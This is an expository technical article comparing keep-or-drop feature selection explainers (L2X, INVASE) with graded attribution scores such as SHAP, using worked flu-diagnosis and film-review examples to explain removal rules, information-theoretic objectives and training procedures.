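# Keep-or-drop feature selection (L2X, INVASE) versus graded importance scores for explaining deep networks

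## Two ways to explain one prediction by its input features

Feature selection and feature attribution are methods for explaining a single output of a trained neural network by its input features, such as the words of a film review, the pixels of an image, or the columns of a patient record. The output might be a 98% probability that the review is favourable. Nobody can tell from the network's weights how it arrived at that number, so researchers build a separate program, called an explainer, to work out which features the output depends on. A selection method returns a short list of features and drops the rest, while an attribution method gives every feature an importance score. The trained network is called the *explained network*, and one input to it, such as a single review, is called an *instance*.

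### One review, explained twice

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced the selection method L2X in *Learning to Explain* and tested it on a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They fixed the length of every explanation at ten words, so a reader sees the review with ten words highlighted. One IMDB review opens "Worth the entertainment value of a rental", praises the car chases and fights, and then concedes that a regular viewer of action films has seen it all before. A ten-word explanation (made up here for illustration, not L2X's output) could highlight *Worth*, *entertainment*, *entertaining*, *competently*, *but*, *nothing*, *really*, *interesting*, *hardly* and *profound*. The highlighting represents a mask, a list of zeros and ones with a one for each kept word, so it doesn't rank the ten words.

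The best-known attribution method is SHAP, which divides an output among the features by Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. SHAP's documentation applies the method to this same review in *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*. The network there gives the review a 0.982 probability of being positive. With all the words blanked out it gives 0.461, and SHAP splits the difference of 0.521 among the words. "Worth" gets +0.164, "interesting" +0.115 and "entertaining" +0.085, while "but" gets −0.114 and "nothing" −0.111. The sign of each graded score shows whether the word raises or lowers the probability, and the size shows by how much. A few scores belong to whole phrases ("fights with the great Van" has +0.026) because the software saves time by not testing every word separately, as SHAP's *text plot* explains.

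The two kinds of explanation can differ even when both are correct. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a simple model. The model returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice", it returns 0.7. "Nice" alone is enough to produce that output, so {"nice"} is a *sufficient subset*, and no smaller one exists. The Shapley scores are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because "good" would have brought the output to 0.6 if "nice" had been missing. Camburu and colleagues count both explanations as ground truth about the model, though of different kinds.

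### One instance at a time

Researchers were studying feature selection decades before L2X, but the older form is global, meaning that it produces one list of useful features for a whole data set. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) illustrates the drawback with a café. On days below 20 °C, the café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate, and on warmer days it depends on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. A global list must include all four drinks, even though at least one is irrelevant on any given day. Instance-wise selection makes a separate list for each day, and temperature belongs on every list because it determines which drinks are relevant. Attribution can also be global or instance-wise, and SHAP's scores for the action-film review are instance-wise.

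Some explainers start from scratch on each instance, including LIME, which fits a small linear model around the instance, and Kernel SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values. Both blank out features in many combinations and run the explained network on each, which Chen and colleagues estimate takes thousands of runs per instance. Trying every subset is infeasible, since the average IMDB review has 231 words and so about $10^{17}$ possible ten-word subsets.

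L2X and its successor INVASE train a second network, the *selector*, on many instances, after which explaining a new review takes one forward pass through it. Such explainers are called *amortized* because the training time is spread over all later explanations. Training time varies a good deal. Ellinson and colleagues measured the total time to train on 10,000 artificial instances and explain 10,000 more, which was 3 seconds for L2X and 79 minutes for INVASE. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trained an explainer for a large image classifier in about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. Including training, this explainer took less total time than the slowest of three per-instance methods after about 1,000 explanations, and less than the fastest after about 19,000.

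Graded scores can also be computed quickly, so speed alone doesn't favor keep-or-drop explanations. *Learn to Rank* and *GRAIL* (2026), an explainer for time series, both produce graded scores. *GRAIL*'s exact version takes 17.9 seconds for each heartbeat in an electrocardiogram. Its amortized version is about a thousand times faster but loses some accuracy on artificial series that contain little signal.

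### Running a network without a feature

The natural way to test whether a feature matters is to remove it and see how the output changes. But a network needs a value for every input, so something has to replace the missing one. The rule for choosing the replacement is the *removal* rule, and a poor one can invalidate the test. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that read table rows as text, points out that blanking out the "5" in "Age: 50" may leave the model with "Age: 0". In an example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking irrelevant parts of a medical image changes the network's output to "healthy" even though the tumour is still clearly visible.

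Two reasonable ways of replacing the same words can give very different measures of their importance. In an example from SHAP's documentation, a sentiment network gives "I like this movie." a 0.994 probability of being positive. Replacing "like" and "this" with a blank marker each lowers the probability to 0.65, but replacing both with a single ellipsis only lowers it to 0.985.

An invented example shows what the common rules do. Of 100 patients, 40 have both fever and chills, 10 have only fever, 10 have only chills and 40 have neither. A network gives a 0.9 probability of flu to patients with both symptoms, 0.5 to those with one and 0.1 to those with none. The explainer removes "chills" for a patient who has both symptoms. In the table, $f$ is the explained network, $x_S$ is the kept values, $X$ is a patient drawn at random, and $X_{\bar S}$ is that random patient's values of the dropped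 features.

| Removal rule | Formula | Output without "chills" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $f(x_S, 0)$ | 0.50 |
| Mean | $f(x_S, \text{mean})$ | depends on $f$ at "half a chill" |
| Draws from the marginal distribution | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | 0.70 |
| Draws from the conditional distribution | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | 0.82 |
| Retrained predictor | $g(x_S)$, trained with features missing | about 0.82 |

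Zero is a poor blank here because it means "no chills", which is information about the patient. The mean is 0.5, a value that no patient has. The *marginal distribution* of chills is its distribution over all the patients, half of whom have them, so the average output is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$. The *conditional distribution* covers only the patients who share the kept value. Of the 50 patients with fever, 40 have chills, so the average becomes $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$. Marginal draws are easy to make, but they produce combinations of values that rarely occur in practice. Conditional draws avoid that but require a model of how all the features depend on one another, which is hard to obtain when there are hundreds of them.

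The retrained predictor avoids that difficulty. It is a second network that learns to reproduce the explained network's output (or the true label) from whatever features remain. The best guess from fever alone is 0.82, so a well-trained predictor gets close to the conditional answer without a model of the features. The drawback is that the explanation then depends on this second network as well as the one being explained.

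### Three choices behind every explainer

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by three choices, one of which is how to remove features. Another is which model behaviour to explain, written as a function $u(S)$ that assigns a value to each subset $S$ of features. This behaviour may be the output itself, or a loss that compares the output on $S$ with the full output or with the true label. The scale of the output can also change which feature ranks first. In the action-film review, "Worth" has the largest score on the probability scale. SHAP's documentation repeats the calculation in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and the score for "but" is then the largest in magnitude, at −1.739 compared with +1.247 for "Worth".

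The remaining choice is how to summarize $u$. With $d$ features, $u has 2^d$ values, too many to show, so a method reduces them to one number per feature or to one subset of features. Covert and colleagues describe selections as "coarse attributions", in which importance is binary.

L2X removes features with a retrained predictor and measures the loss between that predictor's output and the explained network's output on the full input. It returns the subset of fixed size $k$ with the highest $u(S)$. INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) replaces removed features with zeros, using a predictor trained to treat zeros as missing values, and measures the expected loss over the labels the instance could have had. It returns the subset that maximises $u(S) - \lambda|S|$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per kept feature. SHAP averages the explained network's output over conditional or, in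 practice, marginal draws of the removed features. It uses that average directly instead of a loss and returns the Shapley value of each feature.

The three choices are independent, so a selection method could use SHAP's removal rule. But L2X and SHAP, as published, differ on all three, so when one beats the other in a test, the reason may not be that one gives a subset and the other gives scores.

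### Measuring what a subset preserves

L2X and INVASE both need a measure of how much of the output survives when only some features remain. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one probability distribution $q$ serves as a substitute for another, $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two outputs are identical and grows as they move apart. For the patient with both symptoms, the full output is (0.9 flu, 0.1 no flu). Keeping only fever changes the output to (0.82, 0.18), a divergence of 0.036 bits. Dropping both symptoms gives the average over all patients, (0.5, 0.5), a divergence of 0.53 bits. Fever alone is therefore nearly a sufficient subset for this patient.

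Mutual information applies the same idea to the whole population. It measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and Chen and colleagues define it as the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the two and what that distribution would be if they were independent:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(X,Y)}{p(X)\,p(Y)}\right]$$

If we know none of a patient's symptoms, the network's probability of flu is 0.5, which is one bit of uncertainty. The probability is 0.82 if the patient has a fever and 0.18 if not, and the mutual information between fever and the output is 0.32 bits. For both symptoms together, it is 0.42 bits. The difference of 0.10 bits equals the average KL divergence, over all 100 patients, from leaving out chills. This is why L2X, which maximises mutual information, and INVASE, which minimises a KL divergence, have closely related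 goals.

Neither quantity shows whether an explainer found the right features. To test that, researchers generate artificial data from a known formula and compare the kept features with the ones in the formula. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of the relevant features that the explainer kept. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the share of the kept features that are irrelevant. In one of the data sets that Ellinson and colleagues use, some instances have three relevant features and others have five. On an instance with three, a method that always keeps five features can at best keep all three plus two irrelevant ones, for a TPR of 100% and an FDR of 40%. Graded scores have neither rate until someone chooses a cutoff in the ranking. Ellinson and colleagues cut SHAP's ranking at the same fixed number of features as L2X's, but this kind of test doesn't measure the signs and sizes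 of the scores, which set SHAP apart.

### Where the two camps disagree

Much of the dispute is over whether an explanation should identify the features that predict the network's output or the features the network relies on. Suppose the flu network used only fever. Chills would still predict its output fairly well, because the two symptoms tend to occur together, so a selector that chooses features only by how well they reproduce the output could keep chills and drop fever. Whether that is a mistake depends on which kind of explanation the user wants. The same question applies to graded scores, because conditional draws can also give credit to chills.

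Supporters of subsets and supporters of scores also disagree about redundant words. Supporters of subsets can argue that "good" did not contribute to the 0.7 for the two-adjective review, and that a list without it is cleaner. Supporters of scores can reply that the model would have used "good" if the other adjective had been missing, which a user may well want to know. A list of selected words also omits the sign and size of each word's effect, so "Worth" and "nothing" look alike in the ten-word list for the action film even though they push the prediction in opposite directions. However, a score for "good" does not show whether the prediction depended on the word or whether the model would have used it only as a substitute.

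The words a selector keeps may have little to do with why the prediction came out right. The selector reads the whole review, so it can pass its own verdict to the predictor through its choice of which words to keep, a failure known as encoding or leakage. A common argument for selection, made for instance in SLDS-LMU's lecture slides *Instance-wise Feature Selection*, overlooks this when it holds that the source of the predictor's output is unambiguous because the predictor depends only on the masked input.

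## The case for choosing a subset: how L2X works

Most explainers in use in 2018 treated an output as a sum with one term per feature. Chen and colleagues compared L2X with six earlier methods, including SHAP and LIME, and only L2X didn't make that assumption. A sum fits badly when features matter in combination. Suppose a network returns "yes" when two numbers have the same sign and "no" when they don't. Neither number helps predict the output without the other. An explainer that picks a subset can select both numbers without having to split the credit between them, as a sum does.

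Chen and colleagues also wanted an explainer that learns from the whole distribution of inputs. LIME starts from scratch on each instance, so what it learns from one review doesn't help with the next. The L2X selector trains on thousands of real reviews, so it can learn which words tend to accompany a positive output and apply this to reviews it has never seen. After training, it explains an instance in one forward pass. It needs only the outputs of the explained network, not its weights or gradients, so it could also explain a random forest. Amortized explainers that produce scores can share these advantages, so only the argument about sums favors subsets over scores.

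### The ideal subset

In L2X an explainer is a rule $\mathcal{E}$ that takes an instance and returns a subset $S$ of exactly $k$ features. The rule may be random, in which case it returns a probability for each subset. The user chooses $k$. L2X looks for the rule that maximises the mutual information between the kept values and the output:

$$\max_{\mathcal{E}} I(X_S; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S \sim \mathcal{E}(X),\ |S| = k$$

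L2X draws $Y$ from the probabilities of the network being explained, $p_m(y \mid x)$, rather than using the true label. If the network gives a film review a 0.98 probability of being positive, $Y$ is "positive" 98% of the time, whatever the review's true label. So when the network is wrong, the kept words should be the ones that best account for its mistake.

Theorem 1 of *Learning to Explain* describes the best possible rule. For each instance $x$, it picks

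$$S^*(x) = \arg\min_{|S|=k} \ \mathbb{E}_m\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p_m(Y \mid x_S)} \,\Big|\, x\right]$$

The term $p_m(y \mid x_S)$ is the network's average output over all instances that share the kept values, which is the conditional removal rule from the previous section. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_m$ is over labels drawn from the network's output on the full instance.

Chen and colleagues interpret this quantity as the length of a message. A code designed for a distribution $q$ uses $\log_2 (1/q(y))$ bits for the outcome $y$, so likely outcomes get short codewords. Suppose we transmit the network's label for a patient using a code designed by someone who knows only the kept features. The best subset makes this message shortest on average.

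The invented flu network gives a patient with fever and chills a 0.9 probability of flu, and 0.82 if only fever is known. A code based on fever alone uses 0.29 bits for "flu" and 2.47 bits for "no flu". It averages 0.505 bits for this patient, compared with 0.469 bits for a code based on both symptoms. The extra 0.036 bits is the KL divergence calculated in the previous section.

The objective is an average over instances, and the rule can choose a different subset for each one, so we can maximise the objective one instance at a time. For any single instance, a random mixture of subsets can't do better than the best subset in the mixture. The ideal rule therefore involves no randomness, except to break ties.

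This argument treats $p_m(y \mid x_S)$ as if $S$ were fixed in advance. In practice, the selector chooses $S$ based on the whole instance, which makes encoding possible.

### A bound that a network can maximise

The conditional distribution $p_m(y \mid x_S)$ is usually impossible to compute, so L2X replaces it with an estimate $q_S(y \mid x_S)$. The mutual information is the average of $\log_2 p_m(Y \mid X_S)$ plus the entropy $H(Y)$, a measure of how uncertain the output is before we know any features. The entropy doesn't depend on the selection. Putting in the estimate gives a lower bound:

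$$I(X_S; Y) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q_S(Y \mid X_S)\right] + H(Y)$$

An error in the estimate can only lower the right-hand side, and the shortfall is the average KL divergence between the true conditional distribution and the estimate. In the flu example, fever and the output share 0.32 bits of information. With a poor estimate that gives 0.7 to patients with fever and 0.3 to the rest, the bound would be 0.27 bits. Statisticians call the bound *variational* because the method varies $q$ to raise it towards the true value.

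L2X raises the bound by improving the selection and the estimate together. A low bound can result from uninformative features or a bad estimate, and the two causes cannot be distinguished during training. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter companion to *Explaining by Removing*, notes that the information-theoretic interpretation of L2X holds only if the estimate equals the true conditional distribution. Otherwise, L2X finds the subset that lets one particular predictor best approximate the explained network's output.

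Strictly, the bound needs a separate estimate for each of the $\binom{d}{k}$ subsets. One of Chen and colleagues' experiments keeps 4 of 49 image patches, which would take 211,876 estimates. L2X uses a single predictor $g_\alpha$ for all of them, where $\alpha$ stands for the predictor's weights. The predictor always receives an input of full length, written $\tilde{x}_S$, which has the original values of the kept features and zeros everywhere else:

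$$q_S(y \mid x_S) = g_\alpha(\tilde{x}_S, y)$$

Each word enters the network as a vector of numbers called an embedding, and L2X drops a word by setting its whole vector to zero.

Chen and colleagues assume that the features vary continuously. A continuous feature almost never equals exactly zero, so the predictor can treat a zero as a missing feature and adjust its answer. This fails for yes-or-no features such as chills, where zero is also a real value.

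A selector can also use the visible pattern of zeros to pass on its own classification. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) had L2X keep a single pixel of each handwritten digit, and it still classified the digits with 96.0% accuracy.

L2X always fills in missing features with zeros, but the method doesn't require them. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) rewrites the L2X objective as a lower bound on the likelihood of a statistical model that includes a rule for filling in missing features. The same derivation would allow random draws or a learned model of the data instead.

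### Choosing features in a way that allows gradients

Neural networks learn by following gradients, but a hard choice of features doesn't provide useful ones. A small change in the selector's weights usually leaves the same features selected, so the gradient is zero, and when the selection does change, the result jumps. One solution is REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning technique that tries random masks and makes the successful ones more likely, but its gradient estimates are noisy. Chen and colleagues instead used the Gumbel-softmax trick, which they say has lower variance in practice.

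The trick builds on an exact method for drawing one of $d$ features, where feature $i$ has probability $p_i$. For each feature, the method draws a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, computes the noise $G_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, and adds it to $\log p_i$. It then picks the feature with the highest total, which is feature $i$ with probability exactly $p_i$. All the randomness comes from the $u_i$, which don't depend on the selector, so the only step that blocks the gradient is picking the highest total.

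Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, independently replaced that step with a smooth one:

$$C_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \exp\big((\log p_j + G_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The result is a list of positive numbers that add up to 1. The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how close the list is to a real choice. Near zero, almost all the weight falls on the winning feature, but the gradients vary greatly from one draw to the next. High temperatures make the gradients steadier but spread the weight over many features. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training, while Chen and colleagues keep it at 0.1 throughout. Maddison and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients are also biased, because they are computed for the smoothed problem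 rather than the original one.

One draw gives one feature. To get $k$ features, L2X makes $k$ independent draws $C^1, \dots, C^k$ with the same probabilities, and takes the largest value that each feature received in any of them:

$$V_i = \max_{j = 1, \dots, k} C_i^j$$

Suppose three features have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and $k = 2$. The table shows two draws at a temperature of 0.1, calculated from the uniform numbers (0.3, 0.8, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.9).

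| Feature | Probability | First draw | Second draw | Mask value $V_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.013 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.987 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

During training, L2X multiplies each feature by a mask value that is only approximately zero or one, so the predictor receives nearly all of A and B and 2.5% of C.

These two draws landed on different features. The chance that both land on the same one is $0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54$, so the predictor sees only one feature more than half the time. Smoothing doesn't change this probability, because the largest entry of a smoothed draw follows the original probabilities at any temperature, as Maddison and colleagues prove. Chen and colleagues knew about the repeats and accepted them because a scheme that keeps *at most* $k$ features is easier to smooth.

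Better training can't remove the repeats. If the selector puts all its probability on ten words, it gets the most variety by giving each a probability of 0.1. Ten draws then include only 6.5 different words on average, and they include all ten about once in 2,800 attempts. The predictor therefore mostly learns from six or seven words, although the finished explanation has ten.

*Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (Xie and Ermon, 2019) removes the repeats. Its method adds noise to each feature once and takes the $k$ highest totals, which amounts to drawing without replacement. It again uses a smooth approximation for this step. With the probabilities in the table, the method would keep A and B 64% of the time, A and C 31%, and B and C 5%.

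Xie and Ermon illustrate the problem with the review "read the book forget the movie". L2X had a budget of ten words, enough for the whole review, but it kept only part of it, and the sentiment network's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. They attribute this to repeated draws. However, their test setup picks the features with the highest weights instead of drawing at random, so if they produced this example the same way, repeated draws could have affected the result only through training.

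The new sampler improved results on IMDB by at most one percentage point. It also helped slightly when the explainer kept a single sentence. A single draw can't produce repeats, so avoiding them can't account for all of the gain. *SIMPLE* (2022) goes further and passes the predictor a real subset of exactly $k$ features, using smooth quantities only to compute the gradient. One of its tests is the L2X task on beer reviews.

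### Training and explaining

With all the pieces in place, L2X trains the selector's weights $\theta$ and the predictor's weights $\alpha$ together on one objective:

$$\max_{\theta, \alpha} \ \mathbb{E}_{X, \zeta}\left[\sum_{y=1}^{c} p_m(y \mid X) \, \log g_\alpha\big(V(\theta, \zeta) \odot X,\ y\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the number of classes, $\zeta$ is the Gumbel noise, and $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the instance feature by feature. The sum is highest when the predictor gives the masked instance the same class probabilities as the explained network gives the full instance.

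Each training step starts with a batch of instances, which need no labels, and the explained network's outputs for them. The selector assigns a weight to every feature of each instance. L2X then draws the noise, forms the mask and passes the masked instance to the predictor. The gradient of the objective updates the selector and the predictor, but not the explained network.

To explain a new instance, L2X computes the selector's weights $w_\theta(x)$ and returns the $k$ features with the largest ones, without adding noise or using the predictor. It thus computes a weight for every feature but reports only which features are in the top $k$. The weights determine how likely the sampler is to pick each feature. Unlike SHAP attributions, they have no sign and no connection to the size of the change in the output.

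### The synthetic tests

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four artificial data sets, each with ten features. In three of them, the features come from a standard normal distribution and the probability of class 1 grows with a formula:

- In "XOR", the formula is $\exp(X_1 X_2)$, a softer version of the same-sign example.
- In "orange skin", it is $\exp(X_1^2 + X_2^2 + X_3^2 + X_4^2 - 4)$, so one class lies around a sphere.
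- In the "nonlinear additive" set, it is $\exp(-100 \sin(2X_1) + 2|X_2| + X_3 + e^{-X_4})$.

In the remaining data set, $X_1$ acts as a switch. It is drawn from one of two Gaussians, centred at 3 and −3, and the choice of Gaussian determines whether an example uses the orange-skin formula on features 2 to 5 or the nonlinear additive formula on features 6 to 9.

Chen et al. trained a network with three hidden layers on each data set and judged its error rate low enough to assume that it had learned the right features. They then compared L2X with SHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT and two simpler gradient-based methods. Each method ranked the ten features of each of 10,000 instances, and its score on an instance was the median rank of the relevant features. They set $k$ in L2X to the true number of relevant features.

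L2X did best on the nonlinear additive and switch data, and tied for first with SHAP and DeepLIFT on XOR. Every method came close to a perfect score on orange skin. These results don't support the argument against sums. Features in the XOR data matter only in combination, yet SHAP and DeepLIFT, which are both based on sums, did as well there as L2X. The nonlinear additive data, where L2X clearly won, was generated from a sum.

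The median rank can also hide errors. In the switch data every instance has five relevant features, so a perfect ranking puts them in places 1 to 5, with a median of 3. If an explainer puts the switch feature last and the other four first, their ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the median is still 3. The test therefore can't show whether L2X ranks $X_1$ as relevant.

L2X succeeded more clearly on speed. It explained 10,000 instances faster than any competitor, and it was still much faster than SHAP and LIME when its training time was included.

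### Reviews and handwritten digits

No formula gives the right answer for a film review, so Chen and colleagues introduced a measure called *post-hoc accuracy*. They take the instance with zeros in place of the dropped features and run the explained network itself on it, not the predictor. Post-hoc accuracy is the share of $n$ test instances on which the network predicts the same class as it does from the full input:

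$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_y p_m\big(y \mid \tilde{x}^{(i)}_{S}\big) = \arg\max_y p_m\big(y \mid x^{(i)}\big)\right]$$

For the reviews, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, also judged the sentiment from the kept words alone. *Human agreement* is the share of these judgements that match the network's prediction.

| Explained network | Test accuracy | L2X keeps | Post-hoc accuracy | Human agreement |
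|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, IMDB reviews | 90% | 10 words | 90.8% | 84.4% |
| Hierarchical LSTM, IMDB reviews | about 90% | 1 sentence | 84.4% or 84.9% | 77.4% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST digits 3 and 8 | 99.7% | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% | not tested |

The results table in *Learning to Explain* gives the ten-word accuracy as "0.90.8", evidently a misprint for 0.908, since the text gives "over 90%". The one-sentence accuracy is 0.849 in the table but 84.4% in the text. The text's figure may be a copying error, since 84.4% is also the human agreement for ten words.

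In the ten-word experiment, the predictor averages the embeddings of the kept words, so it can't use their order. This probably favours words that express an opinion on their own over words that matter only in a phrase. The one-sentence experiment treats each sentence as a feature. The network being explained is a hierarchical LSTM, which processes the words of each sentence in order and then the sentences in order. An average review has 10.7 sentences, yet the network gives the same classification from one kept sentence as from the full review about 85% of the time.

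One strength of post-hoc accuracy is that the explained network was not trained with the selector, so a code that the selector and predictor learned together doesn't raise the score unless the explained network happens to respond to it too. But the measure compares only predicted classes, so an explanation still counts as a success if the probability of "positive" falls from 0.98 to 0.51.

It also depends on how the network handles inputs unlike those it trained on, which Jethani and colleagues point out as a weakness of this kind of test. The IMDB network reads 400 word positions, so when only ten words are kept, at least 390 positions are blank.

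Zeros cause a different problem for the MNIST digits. The black background pixels have the value zero, so a kept patch of empty background looks exactly like a dropped patch. The main difference between a 3 and an 8 is the empty space on the left of the 3, and post-hoc accuracy can't show whether L2X kept that space.

The human results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The test covered 500 reviews, and the 84.4% agreement from ten words slightly exceeds the 83.3% that other researchers had reported for people reading entire reviews. However, Chen and colleagues left out reviews that people judged neutral from the kept words, including those where the words expressed no sentiment, so the 84.4% excludes some of the least successful explanations. Agreement also shows that the words make sense to a reader, but not that the network relied on them. The published results for reviews and digits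 cover only L2X, so we can't tell from them whether the ten words with the highest SHAP scores would have done as well.

### One budget for every instance

L2X selects the same number of features for every instance, and later researchers focused on this restriction. Yoon and colleagues called it a key limitation of existing methods when they introduced INVASE, and Ellinson and colleagues trace it to the way L2X samples its subsets. Chen and colleagues' own tests hardly expose the problem, because every instance has five relevant features even in the switch data, where the features themselves change from one instance to the next.

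In the flu example, $k = 1$ gives a patient with both symptoms a nearly sufficient explanation, but it fails for a patient with fever and no chills. The network's output for this second patient is 0.5, whereas the prediction is 0.82 from the fever alone and 0.18 from the absence of chills alone. A code based on either prediction needs 1.38 bits on average to transmit the patient's label, while a code that uses no features needs 1 bit, so any one-feature explanation is worse for this patient than an empty one. Setting $k = 2$ fixes this, but it also adds a second symptom to the first patient's explanation, where it saves only 0.036 bits.

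During training, the selector can effectively choose fewer than $k$ features. With $k = 2$, if it gives one feature a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each, both draws land on the same feature 96% of the time, and the predictor learns to rely on that feature alone. But the top-$k$ rule used to produce the explanation still returns two features, and the mask doesn't show that the second had almost no weight.

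## Letting the number of features vary: how INVASE works

INVASE replaces L2X's fixed number of features with a penalty on each feature kept, so explanations can be longer for some instances than for others. Yoon's doctoral thesis, *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine* (2020), which presents the method in full, describes over-explaining as the main danger of choosing too many features. Choosing too few leaves out features that matter. A fixed number can lead to both errors in medical data. Different groups of patients have different risk factors for heart failure, for example, and there is no reason every group should have the same number of them.

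### A price for each feature

Yoon's goal is to find, for each instance, the smallest subset $S$ whose values give the same distribution of the label as the full instance does, so that $p(Y \mid x_S) = p(Y \mid x)$. INVASE relaxes this requirement. It measures the gap between the two distributions by their KL divergence and adds a penalty $\lambda$ for every kept feature:

$$\min_{S} \ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Y \mid x)\,\|\,p(Y \mid x_{S(x)})\big) + \lambda\,|S(x)|\Big]$$

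The table applies this to two patients from the flu example, at a price of 0.1 bits per feature.

| Kept features | Cost for a patient with both symptoms | Cost for a patient with fever only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| One symptom | 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 | 0.38 + 0.10 = 0.48 |
| Both symptoms | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first patient gets a one-feature explanation and the second gets an empty one. L2X can't produce both at any single $k$. The empty list is correct under the objective, because this patient's 0.5 probability of flu equals the average over all patients. But it may still mislead a reader into thinking that neither symptom has any effect, when the network responds to both and the effects of the fever and the absence of chills cancel out.

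The user chooses $\lambda$ instead of $k$. For the patient with both symptoms, a $\lambda$ below 0.036 bits leads to keeping both features, and a $\lambda$ above about 0.5 bits leads to keeping neither. Sun and Wang note in *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) that a large $\lambda$ also tends to make INVASE discard every feature in training, including the useful ones.

A penalty weight that works well on one data set can be far off for another. In its INVASE runs, *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) used weights between 0.1 and 0.2 on six standard artificial data sets, but tried values from 7 to 11 on a separate toy problem. A weight of 0.15 also has no obvious meaning before training starts, unlike a limit of ten words.

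### Three networks

INVASE trains three networks together. The selector reads the whole instance and gives each feature $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being kept. INVASE then makes a separate random draw for each feature, like tossing $d$ coins with different biases. These are *Bernoulli* draws, and because they are independent, the probability of a whole mask $m$ is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(m \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p_i^{\,m_i}(1-p_i)^{1-m_i}$$

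Nothing in this formula fixes the number of ones, so the size of the subset can vary freely.

The predictor $g$ receives the masked instance and estimates the probability of each label. The third network, the baseline $b$, does the same job with all the features. For an instance with label $y$, INVASE compares the two:

$$\hat{\ell}(x, m) = \log b_y(x) - \log g_y(x_m, m)$$

If both networks estimate their probabilities well, the average of this difference over the possible labels is the KL divergence in the objective. The difference is positive when the predictor gave the correct label a lower probability than the baseline did.

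The design comes from *actor-critic* methods in reinforcement learning, in which one network chooses actions, here masks, and another evaluates them. In *Uncertainty-aware INVASE*, Zhong and Zhang (2021) write the selector's reward as $-\hat{\ell} - \lambda|m|$. When the label is a number instead of a class, they use the difference between two regression errors for $\hat{\ell}$.

### One update, step by step

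The selector has to lower the average cost $c(m) = \hat{\ell}(x, m) + \lambda|m|$ over the masks it might draw. With 100 features there are about $10^{30}$ masks, too many to list. INVASE avoids the sum with the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the gradient of the average into an average that sampling can estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\, c(m) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi_\theta}\big[c(m)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\big]$$

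This is the *score-function* gradient, which REINFORCE also uses. It uses only the value of the loss, so INVASE doesn't have to differentiate through the choice of features, which L2X needs the Gumbel-softmax approximation to do. INVASE's predictor trains on exact zeros and ones instead of approximations, and the penalty can count the kept features directly.

If the selector gives fever a probability of 0.9 and chills 0.2 for the patient with both symptoms, INVASE draws the mask (1, 0) with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The selector computes each probability from an unbounded number called a logit, and raising the logit raises the probability. The gradient of $\log \pi$ with respect to logit $i$ is $m_i - p_i$, so for this mask the gradient is (0.1, −0.2).

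Suppose the label is "flu", the baseline gives it a probability of 0.9, and the predictor, given only the fever, gives it 0.82. The loss difference is $\log_2(0.9/0.82) = 0.134$ bits, and the penalty brings the total to 0.234. Multiplying by this total gives a gradient of (0.023, −0.047). Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the logit for fever and raises the logit for chills. Both changes make the mask (1, 0) less likely next time.

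A negative cost reverses both changes. One in ten patients with both symptoms doesn't have flu, and for that label the baseline's estimate is 0.1 and the predictor's is 0.18. The loss difference is −0.848, the cost is −0.748, and the gradient is (−0.075, 0.150). The update raises the logit for fever and lowers the one for chills, which makes the mask more likely.

A single update can therefore point the wrong way. Keeping one symptom gives the lowest loss for this patient, yet nine times out of ten the draw (1, 0) leads to an update away from it. The average update over all four masks and both labels points the right way, because the other masks have higher losses and produce larger updates. It raises the probability of keeping fever and lowers the probability of keeping chills. Training has to average over many draws before this effect appears.

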